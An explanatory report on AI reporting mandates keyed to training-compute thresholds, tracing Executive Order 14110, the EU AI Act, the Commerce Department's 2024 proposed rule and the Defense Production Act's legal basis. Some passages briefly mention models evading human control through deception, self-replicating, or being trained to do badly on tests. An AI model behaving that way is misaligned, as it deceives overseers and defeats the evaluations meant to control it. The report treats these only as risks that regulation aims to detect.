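# Compute notifications and safety test results in AI reporting mandates

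## What does a compute notification report, and why is it called low-burden?

Some governments require the companies that build the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to report on them. The requirement usually depends on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It applies to any developer whose model passes, or will pass, an amount set by law, called a compute threshold. The lightest such requirement is a compute notification, in which the developer tells a public authority who is training a model or plans to, when, and with how much compute.

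Two often-cited compute thresholds are 10²⁶ operations, set by Executive Order 14110, and 10²⁵, set by the European Union's AI Act of 2024. US President Joe Biden signed the order in October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both the order and the Act required more than facts about compute. The order also called for descriptions of security measures and the results of red-teaming (structured testing that tries to bring out a model's dangerous capabilities or flaws), and people still disagree about whether these belonged in the same report as the compute facts.

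### Counting the operations

Most of the operations are additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers, so people usually give the total in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has covered and the chip's performance to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

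A developer can estimate the total before training starts. For an ordinary language model the rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: roughly two (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and roughly four more when the training algorithm works out the correction. Training a model with 10¹² parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, a little above a 10²⁶ threshold. The PPC Land article *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. The rule gives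 the same training compute as the Commission, 7.5 × 10²² operations.

The rule assumes that a model uses every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so the formula should count only the active parameters. If the trillion-parameter model above used only a tenth of its parameters per token, the estimate would drop to 1.2 × 10²⁵, well under the American threshold and just over the European one.

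Reinforcement learning is the other big omission from a count of pre-training tokens. In this later stage of training, the model uses computation to produce many attempts at a task, and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. Heim and Koessler would leave this compute out of the total anyway, because in the cases they knew of, fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the compute of the main training run, and at most about 14% excluding a small robotics model. Measuring it again for every tuned version would also burden everyone involved. They concede that enhancements after the main run can raise capabilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Their 1% figure is also from 2024 and wouldn't fit a developer that runs reinforcement learning at large scale.

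The EU counts more compute than Heim and Koessler do. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines tell providers of general-purpose models to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the total includes the compute for all 100. It excludes compute spent on red-teaming and compute used to train a "parent" model from which the developer distilled the new one. A developer could therefore honestly report different totals for the same model under the two methods. Pistillo and colleagues confirm that the field has no agreed standard.

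Heim and Koessler don't think estimation errors matter very much, because the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 30% error amounts to a little over two months of growth. Errors matter more near a threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, so the true total for the 1.2 × 10²⁶ model could be as low as 0.84 × 10²⁶, which is below a 10²⁶ threshold.

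### Why regulators use it, and what "low-burden" means

Regulators care about risk, but compute is only indirectly related to it. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error (a pattern described by scaling laws), lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater danger. Heim and Koessler point out that each of these relationships is loose, which makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk" overall.

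The case for using compute anyway is mostly practical. It is a single number, and a developer can't easily reduce it without weakening the model. Developers also know it early, because a company about to use tens of thousands of chips has to work out in advance how much computation it will buy. An outsider could in principle check the figure, since cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour without needing to see the model's design or data. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the existing regimes rely on self-reported figures and that none has set up an independent technical check.

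People who call compute-based reporting low-burden may mean either of two things, and it helps to keep them apart.

One reason compute notification is called low-burden is that few companies have to report. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a handful of companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that they do so once or twice a year. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a 10²⁶-operation run at about $70 million, assuming optimistic prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments, so a company that crosses that threshold can presumably afford to file a notification. The number of companies stays small only while the threshold is high relative to the cost of compute. At a threshold of 10²³ operations, Pistillo and colleagues count two models in 2017 and more than 200 by the time they wrote. Heim and Koessler add that the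 amount of computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, which brings smaller firms over any fixed threshold.

"Low-burden" also describes what the report contains. The developer already has the compute information in its training plan and chip bookings, so filing takes only an estimate and a covering letter. The developer does not have to run experiments on the model or judge whether it is dangerous.

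Only this second meaning is a reason to keep reports short. Setting a threshold still leaves the obligation to be chosen, and a threshold that covers five rich companies could come with very heavy duties for them. The same 2025 paper that praises the low burden also suggests that thresholds could trigger audits or risk assessments before a training run begins. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats thresholds as a way to decide which entities an obligation covers.

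### Five steps in what a law can ask for

The choices run from a bare notice to a licence. In rough order of how far they reach into a developer's work, they are:

1. Compute facts. The developer estimates its training compute, notes how it made the estimate, and sends this in with its name and the dates. Under the AI Act, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, providers must file within two weeks of the point at which a model meets the threshold or they expect it to, and must include the estimate and the method. A developer can do this before the model exists.

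2. Descriptions of security measures. The developer writes down how it protects the training process and the model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run). It does not have to improve anything. Executive Order 14110 was of this kind, as Pistillo and colleagues note: it required companies to report their protections and prescribed none. A company with poor security could comply by describing poor security. There is a cost here that compute facts don't carry to the same degree, since an accurate account of a company's defences would be useful to an attacker and the government has to guard it as well.

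3. Results of tests already run. The developer collects the findings of its red-teaming and other evaluations and hands them over, perhaps with an account of what it fixed afterwards. A developer that ran no tests can truthfully answer that it has none.

4. A duty to run tests. That answer no longer works, and the developer needs evaluators, compute to run the tests on, and time in the release schedule. The AI Act requires model evaluations from providers above its threshold. The cost is hard to predict because, as Pistillo and colleagues explain, evaluators have no standard method. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability is also far harder than showing that it has one.

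5. A duty to meet a standard or obtain permission. The developer must change the model or its safeguards until they are good enough, or wait for an official to approve. The AI Act's duties to mitigate systemic risks and to keep adequate cybersecurity are a mild version. A 2024 framework from US Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King would have gone further, with notice of development, evaluation, and a licence before deployment.

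You can't tell from a threshold's size which of these it triggers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tabulates proposals for international AI agreements, two of which would impose licensing or monitoring from 10²⁵ operations and a ban above 10²⁷. The EU also uses 10²⁵ as its threshold for notification.

Some of these steps are larger than others. Describing security measures as well as reporting compute facts adds paperwork and perhaps some embarrassment. Having to run tests, rather than only report existing results, changes how a company uses its staff and time. The American order required companies to report test results but not to red-team their models. Heim and Koessler argue that its reporting requirements still "strongly push companies to take such measures", because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible to the regulator. This is their judgement about incentives, and they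 cite no company that changed its testing as a result.

### Compute as an initial filter

They also thought the push was good, which follows from their general view of what thresholds are for. They argue that metrics that are easy to measure tend to track risk poorly, so cruder metrics should be paired with less burdensome and less final requirements. Compute is very easy to measure and very crude, so in their view it should serve as an initial filter that picks out the few models worth a closer look.

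They argue that crossing the threshold should have two consequences. The developer notifies the government, so that officials can see what is coming. The model also gets further scrutiny through evaluations and risk assessments, so that the company puts adequate resources into understanding it. The evaluations should inform which mitigation measures the company must take, and compute alone should not decide this. They would let compute alone trigger a few precautions, such as strong security during training, provided that a company can drop them if its model turns out to be harmless. They also relax the rule where a threshold is so high that it affects only a few well-resourced companies.

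Capabilities are closer than compute to what regulators worry about, but they are harder to report early and to verify. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and forecasts of capabilities are unreliable. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change test results a lot. A company can also pick the tests that suit it or train a model to do badly on tests, and an outsider needs much deeper access to check the results than to check a count of chip-hours.

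Pistillo and colleagues make the same comparison and reach the same conclusion: a threshold should be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and the weight of the duties should reflect how imprecise a measure compute is. Lennart Heim is an author of both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. *Beyond Training* (2026) offers better support, because it criticises existing thresholds for ignoring the compute that models use after training but still accepts them as a useful pre-screen.

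The argument is that a crude trigger should carry light duties, but it includes evaluations among those duties, and evaluations are not especially light. It therefore only partly supports requiring a notice and nothing more. The developer of a large but harmless model would still have to pay for tests to show that it is harmless. Heim and Koessler would probably reply that companies able to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run can bear this cost, which is reasonable at 10²⁶ operations but becomes less so as compute gets cheaper.

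Critics of Executive Order 14110 say that a simple notice about large training runs turned into safety oversight. They call this "mission creep", a term from commentary on military operations for the gradual growth of an undertaking beyond its original purpose. That use of the term is disputed. The order listed compute facts, security measures and red-teaming results in a single subsection from the day Biden signed it, so its text contains no smaller, earlier duty that later grew. And if Heim and Koessler are right, scrutiny of the model was part of a threshold's purpose all along. A critic can answer that the comparison should be with the older statute on which the order relied, rather than with the order's text.

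## How did safety test results enter the American reporting duty?

If the American duty began as a compute notification and safety results were added later, there should be a proposal, draft or early version of the rule that has developers report only facts about compute. It could appear in the proposals researchers published in the months before Executive Order 14110, the promises AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, the order itself, or the Commerce Department's two attempts to carry it out.

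### What researchers proposed in 2023

After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, some policy researchers worried that governments couldn't see what AI companies were building. Several proposed reports to fix this but differed over how much the reports should contain.

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers register each large model with a government office. They would fill in a short, confidential form describing the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Developers would keep the model and the data files. The threshold for registration would be near or slightly above GPT-4, based on both size and capabilities, with training compute as one way of measuring size.

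The proposed registry would include a model's "known capabilities". Developers learn these largely through testing, so registry entries would contain some test results, at least in summary. But they would cover only what the developer already knew, and the proposal contained no duty to run tests or describe safeguards. Hadfield and colleagues wrote that registration would not necessarily bring any other substantive requirements "at this point".

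The form was short, but the penalty for skipping it was severe. Deploying an unregistered model or using its services would be unlawful, and a developer that filed a deceptive entry could lose its registration. The proposal also described registration as a foundation for licensing, in case policymakers later wanted licences for some uses, such as managing the power grid. Critics could fairly cite that passage as evidence of mission creep.

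Hadfield later proposed a registry with a longer form in *AI Model Registries* (October 2024), written with new co-authors, including McKernon and Glasser, and in collaboration with Cuéllar and O'Reilly. The paper's summary describes a database in which developers would have to file "specific safety-relevant information" as well as standard commercial details before public deployment. But the American order had already required safety results a year earlier.

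In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone asked for much more information about tests, which labs would share voluntarily. They wrote for the British government, in the week that three leading AI labs promised it early access to their models. In their proposed pilot, labs would send the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence a "training run report" in two parts. The part on compute would give the number of operations, the GPU-hours, the number and type of chips, how the lab had networked them, and where they were. The part on capabilities would give the model's intended uses, its benchmark scores, and every evaluation the lab had run, with the results, including evaluations for cyber-offence, self-proliferation and weapon design. The lab would also say who had done the testing and how large the effort was. It would file increasingly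 complete versions of the report, ideally the first a month before training and another a month before deployment.

They gave a separate reason for each part. Compute figures help officials forecast how capable later models will be, and so how quickly they need to make policy. Evaluation results help officials identify the risks of a particular model. With compute figures alone, the Office would know that a large model was coming but have little idea what it could do.

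One of their footnotes quotes an idea much closer to a compute-only report, from the British government's white paper on AI regulation. The white paper suggested monitoring the compute that developers use to train large language models, because compute is easier to assess than data or talent, and said this could involve statutory reporting for models over a certain size. This was a tentative suggestion for Britain, not the United States.

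The most ambitious proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), combined safety standards, registration and reporting to let regulators see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcing the standards. Its advice on reporting was fairly restrained. It listed voluntary disclosure, mandatory reports, audits and whistleblower protection as options, and advised regulators to collect only clearly necessary information and show it to few people. Test results came in through the safety standards, which would require developers to arrange for outside experts to test a model, particularly before release, with the results going to the public or an appropriate regulator.

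These proposals are not fully independent of one another. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists Whittlestone as one of its six main authors and Hadfield among its other authors, alongside staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The proposals still differed on many points, including whether reporting should be compulsory, but all were meant to give governments some information about what models can do.

### The companies' promises

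In the same month as the registry proposal, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) presents the commitments as a first step and starts from the principle that companies must make sure their products are safe before introducing them to the public.

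The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments. The first was to red-team models, both internally and with outsiders, in areas including misuse, societal risks and national security concerns such as biology and cybersecurity. Another was to share information about safety risks. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* adds self-replication to the subjects of the tests. It also says that organisations would share information with each other about dangerous or emergent capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

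No law enforced these commitments, but companies likely to train the largest models had now said publicly that they would run these tests. Three months later, the administration could therefore require companies to report results without requiring them to run tests, and reasonably expect to receive some. That may be why the order took this form, though its text doesn't give that explanation.

### The order's three clauses

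Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a)(i) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports, "on an ongoing basis", from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or showing an intent to. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines such a model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful across many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Examples of these tasks are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if it has safeguards that block these uses.

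A definition like that is hard to apply without evidence of what a model can do, and the order used compute as a stand-in. Until the Secretary set other technical conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were primarily biological sequences. The developer of such a model had to report under three clauses.

Clause (A) covers ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing or producing these models, including the physical and cyber protections that keep the training process safe from sophisticated threats.

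Clause (B) covers who owns and possesses the model weights, and again the physical and cyber measures that protect them.

Clause (C) covers a finished model's performance in relevant red-team tests and the company's measures to meet safety objectives, such as mitigations that improve performance on those tests.

None of the three clauses listed the amount of training compute. A developer would presumably report it under clause (A), since it is hard to describe a planned training run without it, and the developer had to work it out anyway to check the threshold. The only computing figure that the subsection expressly required was for computing clusters, whose owners also had to report. For models, compute determined who had to file, and the filing covered activities, protections and tests. A later administration could not have kept any one clause as a pure compute notification, because even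 clauses (A) and (B) also required developers to report security measures.

Clause (C) relied on guidance that nobody had written yet. The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, 270 days to establish guidelines for red-teaming. The Secretary had to start requiring reports 180 days earlier than that. An interim sentence filled the gap. Until NIST's guidance was ready, a company had to include the results of any red-teaming it had conducted on four subjects:

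- whether the model lowers the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of exploits for them
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that the model replicates or propagates itself

It also had to describe the related safety measures. Three of the four subjects correspond to those the Center for AI Safety highlights from the July commitments (biology, cybersecurity and self-replication). The remaining subject, influence on "real or virtual events", is broad enough to cover both a model that runs social media accounts and one that operates machinery.

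The interim version was narrower than the permanent one in that it covered only four subjects. But it included any test on those subjects, however the company had designed it, whereas the permanent version would cover only testing based on NIST's guidance.

Both versions concern tests that a company has already run. In a summary from the week Biden signed the order, the law firm Covington nevertheless read it as requiring "red-teaming and the reporting of information". The text supports only the reporting requirement. Section 4.2 does not tell companies to test a model, and NIST's guidelines were meant to enable developers to run red-teaming tests. If an experienced law firm read a testing duty into the order, some of its clients probably did too.

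### The survey of January 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls and surveys the industries that supply the military, was responsible for collecting the reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, it issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. According to the Bureau's later notice in the Federal Register (2024), the survey collected information required under section 4.2(a). That section includes the red-teaming clause, and the clause's interim version applied because NIST's guidance wasn't due until July.

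The first collection that the Bureau describes therefore covered safety results. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls it a "pilot survey" and makes clear that it was mandatory.

Later comments from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which has nearly 400 member companies, give some idea of the questions. In its *Response to RIN 0694-AJ55* (2024), SIIA wanted the Bureau to update the benchmarks it used to assess models' general performance and to refine its questions on dangerous-capability evaluations. It also thought the questions should reflect the limited role of external evaluators and put less weight on the concept of a "pause" in development or deployment.

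This evidence is indirect and doesn't show the Bureau's wording. If SIIA described the survey accurately, the Bureau was asking about more than red-teaming results. The order's three clauses don't mention general benchmarks. A policy on pausing could perhaps count as a measure to meet safety objectives under clause (C), but that reading is strained because the clause refers to measures the company has already taken. The Bureau treats survey answers as confidential business information, so outsiders can't tell whether companies sent detailed results or brief assurances.

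### The procedure in the proposed rule

In September 2024 the Bureau proposed to replace the one-off survey with a standing duty. The same rule would have covered large computing clusters. Models that developers train mainly on biological data would have had a separate survey. For everyone else who trains models, the procedure was:

1. A company that is conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or plans one within six months, notifies the Bureau by email each quarter. The dates are 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. The April email covers plans up to 15 October.
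2. The Bureau sends the company questions. The company has 30 calendar days to answer all of them.
3. If the email or the answers are incomplete, the Bureau tells the company, which has 14 days to send a corrected version. This repeats until the submission is complete.
4. If the Bureau needs the answers clarified, it sends further questions. The company has 7 days to reply and can request an extension.
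5. A company that no longer has any such activities confirms this each quarter. After seven confirmations in a row it can stop, until it plans another large run.

Companies that had already completed the January survey would report only additions and changes.

The six-month look-ahead works well for training runs planned far in advance but less well for those decided on quickly. A company that decided on 20 April to begin a run on 1 May would not have to mention it until 15 July, and its answers to the Bureau's questions might not arrive until mid-August, when the run could be nearly over. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, suggested in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) that the Bureau base the reporting frequency on the typical length of large training runs.

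The email in the first step is almost a compute notification on its own. It identifies the company and the planned run, and shows that the run exceeds the threshold. Because the Bureau had separated the notice from the questionnaire, it could in principle have required only the notice. But under the proposal, the questions automatically followed every notification, and getting answers to them was the rule's main purpose. The Commerce Department announced the rule as a way to obtain "detailed reporting", including the results of red-teaming.

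### Where the rule went beyond the order

The rule's text lists four topics that the Bureau's questions "must address, but may not be limited to". The first three follow the order's clauses closely. The fourth is other information about the safety and reliability of dual-use foundation models, or about activities or risks that present national security concerns.

The President's order has no such clause, but in the preamble to the proposed rule, the Bureau listed it as the fourth item that section 4.2(a)(i) "mandates". A paragraph later, the Bureau referred to developers' "obligations 1–3", omitting the fourth. Perhaps somebody added that item late and didn't update the cross-reference.

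The Bureau could defend the addition by citing the opening words of section 4.2(a), which give the purpose as ensuring "safe, reliable, and effective AI". Other information on safety and reliability clearly serves that purpose. The Bureau also wrote that section 4.2(a) dictates "much of" what companies must report, which implies that some of the content came from elsewhere.

A neighbouring provision of the order weakens this defence. Section 4.2(c), which covers cloud companies whose foreign customers train large models, requires reports to include certain items "at a minimum", plus any additional information that the Secretary identifies. Section 4.2(a)(i), which covers model developers, has no equivalent words. The drafters knew how to let the Commerce Department extend a list, but they wrote a closed one for model developers. So the fourth topic and the phrase "may not be limited to" both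 go beyond the order. The Bureau may still have had the power to add them under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 statute on which the order relied.

The rule also widened the red-teaming topic by dropping the order's reference to NIST. Under the order, once NIST had issued guidance, a company would report on tests that followed it. Under the rule, a company would report its results in any "relevant AI red-team testing", whoever had designed the tests. The reference may have been dropped because NIST's guidance was unfinished. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) cites NIST guidelines on managing the risk that people misuse such models, which were still a public draft in July 2024.

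The preamble also shows how the Bureau might have wanted to use the extra scope. The Bureau wanted to know how companies train their models to respond to different kinds of inputs, the results of tests related to reliability, and companies' cybersecurity resources and practices. Reliability tests other than red-teaming would fit under the fourth topic but, after NIST's guidance, probably under none of the order's clauses.

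The proposed text expanded the duty modestly, by adding one topic and one open-ended phrase and omitting one limit. The duty could have grown much more in practice, because the Bureau would write the questionnaire itself and the text didn't require it to consult anyone before changing the questions.

### Five thousand hours

The Bureau estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. It thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. The lower end is zero because the model threshold, by the Bureau's account, exceeded all or virtually all models then in use. If 15 companies reported, each would spend an average of about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours a quarter, which is roughly two weeks' work for one person. If five reported, the average would be 1,000 hours a year. The 15 include owners of computing clusters,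 some of whom might have no models to test, so the average probably understates the work for developers that do have models to test.

Most of those hours must be for answering the Bureau's questions, since an email about a planned training run doesn't take two weeks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, said a company would need to involve the teams that manage computing infrastructure, build models, run evaluations and red-teaming, and forecast customers' demand for compute, with lawyers supporting all of them. Few companies would have had to report, but those that did could no longer have just copied the information from a training plan.

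SIIA and the Chamber both thought the estimate was too low. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) objected most strongly, writing in *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work. None of the three gave its own estimate. All three wanted fewer reports and so had a reason to complain, but the Chamber's list of teams makes the complaint believable.

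The financial burden looks small. At an assumed $300 an hour, 333 hours cost about $100,000, while Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run at the threshold costs about $70 million. The true reporting cost could be ten times higher and still be under 2% of the chip rental. The stronger complaint is that quarterly reports take people away from red-teaming, because those who can explain the results are mostly those who run the tests.

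### Commenters who wanted more, and commenters who wanted less

The Bureau took comments until 11 October 2024. It welcomed views on everything but said it was particularly interested in the quarterly schedule, data storage, and the thresholds. Commenters also wrote about what the questionnaire should contain, although the Bureau hadn't listed that among its particular interests.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, wanted far more detail about tests. In its comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) asked for companies to hand over the raw data from red-teaming, including anomalous results that a tidy report might discard. He argued that companies usually report averages, but that the Bureau needs to see the extremes for risks such as a biological attack. If a model gives dangerous help in 2 of 1,000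 attempts, the average is close to zero and hides the two attempts that matter. Where a company couldn't share the raw data, he wanted it to report at least the range and distribution.

Chaudhry also wanted anonymised profiles of the testers, with their expertise, experience and conflicts of interest. He reasoned that if people who know little biology test a model for biological risks and find nothing, the Bureau has learned very little. A test result alone doesn't show how qualified the testers were, so a duty to report results arguably has to cover information about the testers before the results are useful.

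Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, was more concerned with what companies might leave out. It wanted a protected or anonymous channel for employees to tell the Bureau that a report was misleading, and quarterly interviews with staff the Bureau would choose from a company roster. It also wanted companies to forecast when they or others would develop models with particular dangerous capabilities, and to fill in a short summary that non-experts could read.

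Several of these groups thought quarterly reports would be too slow in an emergency. Palisade wanted notice within five days of any major capability improvement with imminent implications for national defence. Chaudhry wanted unforeseen dual-use capabilities reported within a week. MIRI suggested ad hoc reports of significant unanticipated developments. These duties are closer to an incident report than to a compute notification, because a discovery triggers them rather than a set date. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the requirements and urged Congress to authorise them explicitly.

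The business groups wanted looser rules, mostly on timing. The Chamber wanted one report a year, and SIIA and CCIA wanted one or two. CCIA also wanted companies to have 60 days to answer questions instead of 30, and to file a simple confirmation when nothing had changed since the last report. All three groups worried about leaks. The Chamber and CCIA wanted the reports exempt from freedom of information requests, while SIIA wanted the Bureau to clarify whether they would be. CCIA and SIIA didn't trust email for sending such sensitive material.

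On content, CCIA wanted the Bureau to collect "only essential data points" and to develop the questionnaire through an open consultation. SIIA wanted the Bureau to request only records narrowly tailored to national defence, and warned that too much data could be unusable for officials. But in the same comment, SIIA also asked for more open-ended questions so that companies could explain how their safety practices were changing. Such questions would make it less burdensome for companies to answer honestly, and would probably make the reports longer.

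Omaar wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. She objected to using compute as the trigger, since a smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger one. She wanted thresholds based on performance, as well as adjustments for open-source projects, where it's often unclear who owns a model. Performance thresholds would have made tests more important, because only a test can show whether a model has crossed one.

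None of these four business-side comments asked the Bureau to drop test results and return to compute facts. This is weaker evidence of consent than it seems, because the Bureau had told commenters that the order dictated much of the content, so arguing against red-teaming results would have meant arguing with the President. Trade associations are also unlikely to object publicly to something leading AI companies had already promised to do. The omission does suggest that in October 2024 the active dispute was about the frequency, detail and secrecy of reporting.

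### The revocation, and the missing first stage

Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, so the quarterly emails never began, and nobody knows which commenters' advice the Bureau would have followed. The revocation removed all three clauses rather than limiting the duty to facts about compute.

No stage of the American sequence covered compute alone. The registry proposal was the American plan that came closest, but it also included known capabilities. The companies promised to red-team their models before the government required any of them to report a training run. The order's first clause combined information about compute with security measures, and its third clause covered test results. The first survey followed the order. The email in the 2024 rule is the nearest thing to a simple notification, but it came last, and the Bureau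 designed it as the first step toward a questionnaire.

The charge of mission creep therefore doesn't explain how test results entered the reporting duty. It better fits 2024, when the Bureau expanded a duty that already covered safety by adding a fourth topic, leaving its list of questions open and dropping the limit to NIST-based tests. To find an older, narrower duty for comparison, a critic would have to go back to the Bureau's ordinary industrial surveys under the Defense Production Act, in which companies mostly report on things like employment, finances, production and supply chains.

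## Did the Defense Production Act allow the government to ask for safety results?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could make private industry supply what the military needed. Its best-known powers let a president put government orders ahead of a factory's other orders, or pay companies to expand production. Executive Order 14110 relied instead on section 705, a power to collect information.

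### What section 705 allows

*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the President obtain information, require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony from any person, as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Defense Production Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence to make clear that this power covers information for industry studies, which assess how well the country's industrial base can support the national defense. The section limits the purposes for which the President can collect information, but not the kind of information.

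It also requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they start, and to make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. A person who wilfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that rents $70 million of chips for one training run, but its executives would take the prison term more seriously.

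The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal fits poorly with the duty to define the scope first. It would have let the Bureau ask questions that "may not be limited to" the listed topics, and one of those topics was a catch-all for other safety and national security information. The Bureau could perhaps have fixed this by defining the scope each time it wrote a questionnaire.

The Bureau explained in the Federal Register that its ordinary surveys under section 705 also cover technology capabilities, research and development, and competitive outlook. Some include a few non-standard questions to suit the industry or the agency that requested the survey. Newsroom America describes a November 2026 survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on what is holding back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) in the defence supply chain. The barriers it covers include cost, timelines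 and qualification (showing that a part meets requirements). So asking about product testing isn't new for these surveys. But the AI reports would have been quarterly, and safety questions would have made up a large part of them.

Under Section 705(d), if a company requests confidential treatment for its answers, or the President considers them confidential, nobody may publish or disclose them unless the President determines that withholding them would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. The company doesn't have to prove that the information is a trade secret. Wilful disclosure carries the same maximum penalties as wilful refusal to answer. A president could release an alarming test result on defence grounds, but not just because customers or researchers would find it useful.

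The rule is less clear about sharing within the government. Until 1992, a separate paragraph on information collected by a price-control office in the early 1950s barred disclosure to other federal agencies as well as to the public, with some exceptions. The general rule does not explicitly bar disclosure to other agencies. Since the Bureau usually runs its surveys at the request of other agencies, a developer should probably expect them to see its answers.

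### The Commerce Department's four reasons

The Bureau's 2024 proposal had to connect AI safety to this statute, and it gave four reasons for collecting the reports.

One purpose was to find out how many American companies were developing dual-use foundation models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so, and what characteristics the models had. The government could then decide whether to stimulate development. This is an ordinary industry study, and facts about compute would supply much of the information it needs. It supports questions about training plans, computing clusters and ownership of model weights, but gives no reason to ask for red-teaming results.

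The Bureau's concern about reliability does support asking for test results. Makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI models, and the Bureau worried that unpredictable behaviour could cause accidents that injure or kill people, so it asked how developers trained and tested their models. Whether American industry can supply a reliable product is fairly clearly a question about the industry's capabilities. But this reason fits ordinary reliability tests better than tests for help with biological weapons, because a model that can't help a terrorist could still misread a radar signal.

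A military buyer could also get reliability results by requiring them in a contract. In *Every Quarter, On the Quarter* (2024), the law firm Covington & Burling told government contractors that the proposed survey might identify capabilities the government was eager to buy and gaps it might help to fill.

The government asked about security measures because hostile actors could disable or manipulate a model through a cyberattack, and officials couldn't rely on a model without knowing how well its developer protected it. That is a reason to ask about tampering with a model or its training process. It is a weaker reason to ask how a company prevents theft of the weights, because the original model still works after a thief has copied it.

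The Bureau dealt with theft under its remaining reason, which was that foreign adversaries or non-state actors might use the models to develop weapons and other dangerous technologies. For this reason, it asked for the results of red-teaming on the order's four interim subjects, from biological weapons to self-replication. Officials would use the results to decide whether to invest in the defence industrial base to counteract these capabilities or prevent theft and misuse. This reasoning works quite well for cyberattacks, because if a test showed that a model could break into common software, officials could fund companies that make defences. It's harder to say what industrial investment would counteract self-replication.

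Facts about compute therefore fit the sentence on industry studies more easily than the results of dangerous-capability tests do. But they don't serve the other three purposes, and a count of operations can't show whether a model is safe to put in an aircraft.

The Bureau also left out some of the strongest support for its case. It quoted only the first sentence of the Act's definition of "national defense", which includes military production, homeland security and "any directly related activity". The next sentence adds emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". A test of whether a model can attack power grids bears directly on protecting infrastructure, and the government could make that connection without an argument about investment.

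### The argument that the order went too far

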